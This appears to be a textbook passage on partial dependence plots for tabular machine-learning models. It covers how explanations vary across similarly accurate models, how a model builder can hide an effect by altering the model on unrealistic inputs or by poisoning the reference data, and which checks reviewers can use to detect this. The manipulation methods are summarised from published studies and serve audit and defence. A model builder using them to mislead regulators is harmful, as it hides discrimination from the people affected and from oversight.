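In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) studied 35 regression data sets to see how well the best model's profile represents those of the other models. For each data set, automatic software spent up to six minutes training models, usually between 13 and 22. The researchers kept every model whose typical error on test data was within 5% of the best model's, and averaged their PD profiles. To put a band around this average, they repeatedly drew the same number of models at random from those kept, allowing repeats, and averaged the profiles of each draw. Coverage is the share of the best model's profile that lies inside this band.

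In six data sets only the best model qualified, so there was nothing to compare. Coverage in the other 29 ranged from 14% to 100% and was below 70% in 15 of them. It tended to be lower when a larger share of the trained models qualified (rank correlation −0.53, 95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.19). Cavus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of explanations in a larger set of good models.

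However, the band shows how much the models' average would change with a different draw of models, not how much the models differ. The average becomes more stable as more models are included. If the curves of m models have a standard deviation of s at some feature value, a 95% band reaches roughly 1.96s/√m to either side of their average. For 21 models this is 0.43s. If the heights of the curves are normally distributed, only about a third of the models are that close to the average, so a typical good model would have a coverage of about 33%.

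Very small sets have the opposite problem. With two models, a quarter of the draws contain only the first and a quarter only the second, so the band covers both curves. With three, one draw in 27 (3.7%) consists entirely of the highest curve, and the same share consists entirely of the lowest. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% band cuts off at each end, so the band still reaches both curves. With four, only one draw in 256 consists entirely of the highest curve, and the highest and lowest curves can fall outside the band. The published results fit this pattern. Every data set listed with two or three qualifying models has coverage of at least 96%, and none listed with four or more exceeds 84%. Much of the correlation of −0.53 may therefore come from the method itself.

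The best model's plot can have low coverage and still describe that model perfectly. The average profile may be no closer to the truth, since it can combine one good curve with several that share a mistake. An analyst can see how far the models differ by drawing all their curves, or a band that contains most of them.

The comparison is still a useful warning in individual cases. For temperature in a data set on forest fires, the best model's profile slopes slightly downwards, while the average profile of the qualifying models clearly rises. In that data set, 21 of the 22 trained models qualified, which suggests that the features predict the outcome poorly and that accuracy is little help in choosing a model. For the surface area of buildings in an energy data set, the best model's profile and the average profile of four models both fall steeply at about the same point, and coverage is 90%.

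Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, apply a similar method to classification. They trained 100 random forests on resampled answers from 34,646 adults in Brazil to predict who would score high on short screening questions. Their plots do show the models' spread, with a band containing the middle 95% of the forests' profiles. Predicted risk declines with age, starting at about age 50 for anxiety, and is highest among the least educated. It also peaks between 1 and 3 a.m., perhaps because anxious people are more likely to be awake then. The study set no accuracy cut-off and used only random forests, so the band shows how much refits of one method vary. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media, and most were women.

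Averaging the models, as Breiman suggested, makes predictions more stable. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) cautions that this doesn't resolve the underlying ambiguity, and that the average can do worse than the best single model when the models vary widely on tests under unusual conditions. It recommends reconsidering how the problem is set up, which may mean collecting different data.

### Changing the model to hide an effect

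A model's builder can also exploit this freedom deliberately. Under their guidelines, US state insurance regulators expect insurers that set prices with tree-based models to supply plots relating each feature to the predicted outcome. An insurer with something to hide would have a reason to make those plots look harmless.

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows that a PD plot can be made misleading without tampering with the data. The modified model keeps the original predictions for nearly all real cases but returns different values for the unrealistic combinations of features that PD software also feeds to it. The builder chooses these values to bring the average to whatever height they want. Xin and colleagues can thus deliberately produce the flat profile for x₁ that arose by accident in the earlier example, where one of the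 four models that agree on every real case used only x₂.

They tested the method on three data sets:

| Data | Features whose curves they altered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 French car insurance records | Driver's age and value of the car | Both curves nearly flat |
| More than 5,800 offenders in Florida, with reoffending as the outcome | Age and race | Both curves nearly flat |
| Simulated, with correlations of only 0.3 | One feature that matters and one that doesn't | The first curve nearly flat, the second rising |

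In the simulation, many weak correlations were enough to hide a feature's effect. The modified model kept about 92% of the original predictions, so about 8% of real cases could get different predictions. Hiding an effect more completely generally changes more real predictions, and the method wouldn't work for a feature independent of all the others.

*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives theoretical limits that help explain why the deception works. The PD profiles of two models can differ by no more than the largest difference between the models' outputs, but that maximum includes impossible inputs. Conditional curves average only over cases that have the plotted value, so only differences on realistic inputs affect them. A modified model that matches the original on every realistic case therefore has the same conditional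 curves, even if its PD profiles differ.

The builder can also manipulate breakdown plots. If they flatten a feature's PD curve at the average prediction, a breakdown that starts with that feature will give it a bar of about zero for everyone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same weakness in LIME and in a common way of estimating Shapley values. Both methods run the model on unrealistic inputs, so it can discriminate on real data and still receive neutral explanations. Researchers are still working on defences. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to foil attacks on SHAP and LIME, and *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests a new explanation method on classifiers that depend on race or gender but have a decoy feature to hide it. Neither defence is designed for PD plots.

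### Changing the reference data instead

Someone who chooses the reference data can change a PD plot without changing the model. Suppose a model returns 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If x₂ is positive in 80% of the reference data, the PD profile for x₁ rises from 0.2 for negative values to 0.8 for positive ones. If x₂ is positive in 20% of the data, the profile falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and at 50% it is flat.

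Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, searched for such changes automatically. For one of their models, a support vector machine that predicts heart disease, they could make the curve for age slope upwards or downwards by altering only the patients' blood pressure and maximum heart rate in the reference data. They could hide or exaggerate the difference between men and women by altering three features. The features' distributions changed little on average, but that average appears to include the many features they left alone.

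How far the curve can move depends on the model. An additive model's curve keeps its shape whatever the reference data, so the shape can be manipulated only if the model has interactions. In the experiments, neural networks, support vector machines and deep decision trees were the most vulnerable, and random forests were fairly robust. The shifts were small for the heart data, though. The largest average in the main comparison corresponds to a typical change of about 0.03 in probability after centring, which could reverse a gentle slope but would be too small to hide a steep one.

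Replacing 10% of the reference data can move any point on a partial dependence curve of probabilities by at most 0.10, because no row's prediction can change by more than 1. This limit doesn't apply to small edits made to every row. A manipulation can be invisible in histograms, since shuffling a column changes its relationship with the other columns but not its own distribution.

Conditional averaging does not protect against this manipulation. In the 2024 experiments with neural networks, adversarial changes to the reference data could often move the curves drastically for a diabetes model but had much less effect for a simulated data set. On average, conditional curves were less robust than PD profiles.

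### Checks for an outside reviewer

A reviewer who can run the model but not read its code can combine several checks. The table shows what each is likely to detect.

| Check | Modified model | Altered reference data | Other good models with different curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw all the individual curves | Often | No | No |
| Choose the reference data independently | No | Yes | No |
| Compare with accumulated local effects (ALE) | Probably | Not if ALE uses the same altered data | No |
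| Compare predictions for real subgroups | Yes | Yes, with genuine records | No |
| Fit simpler models | Sometimes | Only with genuine records | Yes |

Individual curves can expose a modified model because it often has to make extreme predictions to give the average curve the desired shape. In the Florida data, Xin and colleagues found that the curves looked abnormal after the attack, but only when they drew all of them. The curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less, and a more careful attacker might make the anomalies harder to see. If the attacker alters the reference data instead, every curve still shows the model's real predictions and may look normal. If the curves vary widely in shape, though, the reviewer can tell that the average depends heavily on the choice of data.

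The reviewer should therefore collect the reference data independently, or draw a random sample from records that the model's owner cannot edit. This protects against altered data but not against a modified model, because the software will create unrealistic combinations of feature values from any data set with correlated features. Xin and colleagues' plots were misleading even for cases held out from training.

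With narrow intervals, ALE mostly avoids the inputs on which a modified model behaves differently. A large gap between the PD and ALE curves is therefore worth investigating, although it can have causes other than tampering. A plausible ALE curve does not prove that nobody has tampered with the model. When Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues added random noise to the weights of neural networks, the ALE curves often changed much less than the PD profiles, even though the models had changed drastically.

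Comparing real subgroups is the hardest check to evade. A reviewer could compare an insurance model's predictions for real drivers under 25 with its predictions for those in their forties. The builder cannot hide a gap between the groups without changing the predictions that customers receive. The gap may come from driving experience or the type of car rather than the model's use of age, so the reviewer should also compare drivers with similar experience and cars, if there are enough of them.

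A reviewer can train an additive model to imitate the original model's predictions on real cases. Its curves should roughly resemble the PD profiles, and Xin and colleagues suggest treating a discrepancy as a reason for suspicion, although interactions and ordinary extrapolation can also cause discrepancies. The reviewer can also train simple models on the actual outcomes, and these may be nearly as accurate as the original but have different profiles. This second check is the only one in the table that can reveal that an honest plot describes just one of many similarly accurate models. It may also show that a complicated model is unnecessary.

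All these checks assume that the reviewer has the model actually in use. The reviewer could detect a substitute by rerunning the model on a sample of past cases and comparing its outputs with the recorded decisions, provided the records are genuine. Xin and colleagues advise against using PD plots to show that a model treats a sensitive feature such as age or race fairly, particularly when the company supplying the plots has an interest in the result.
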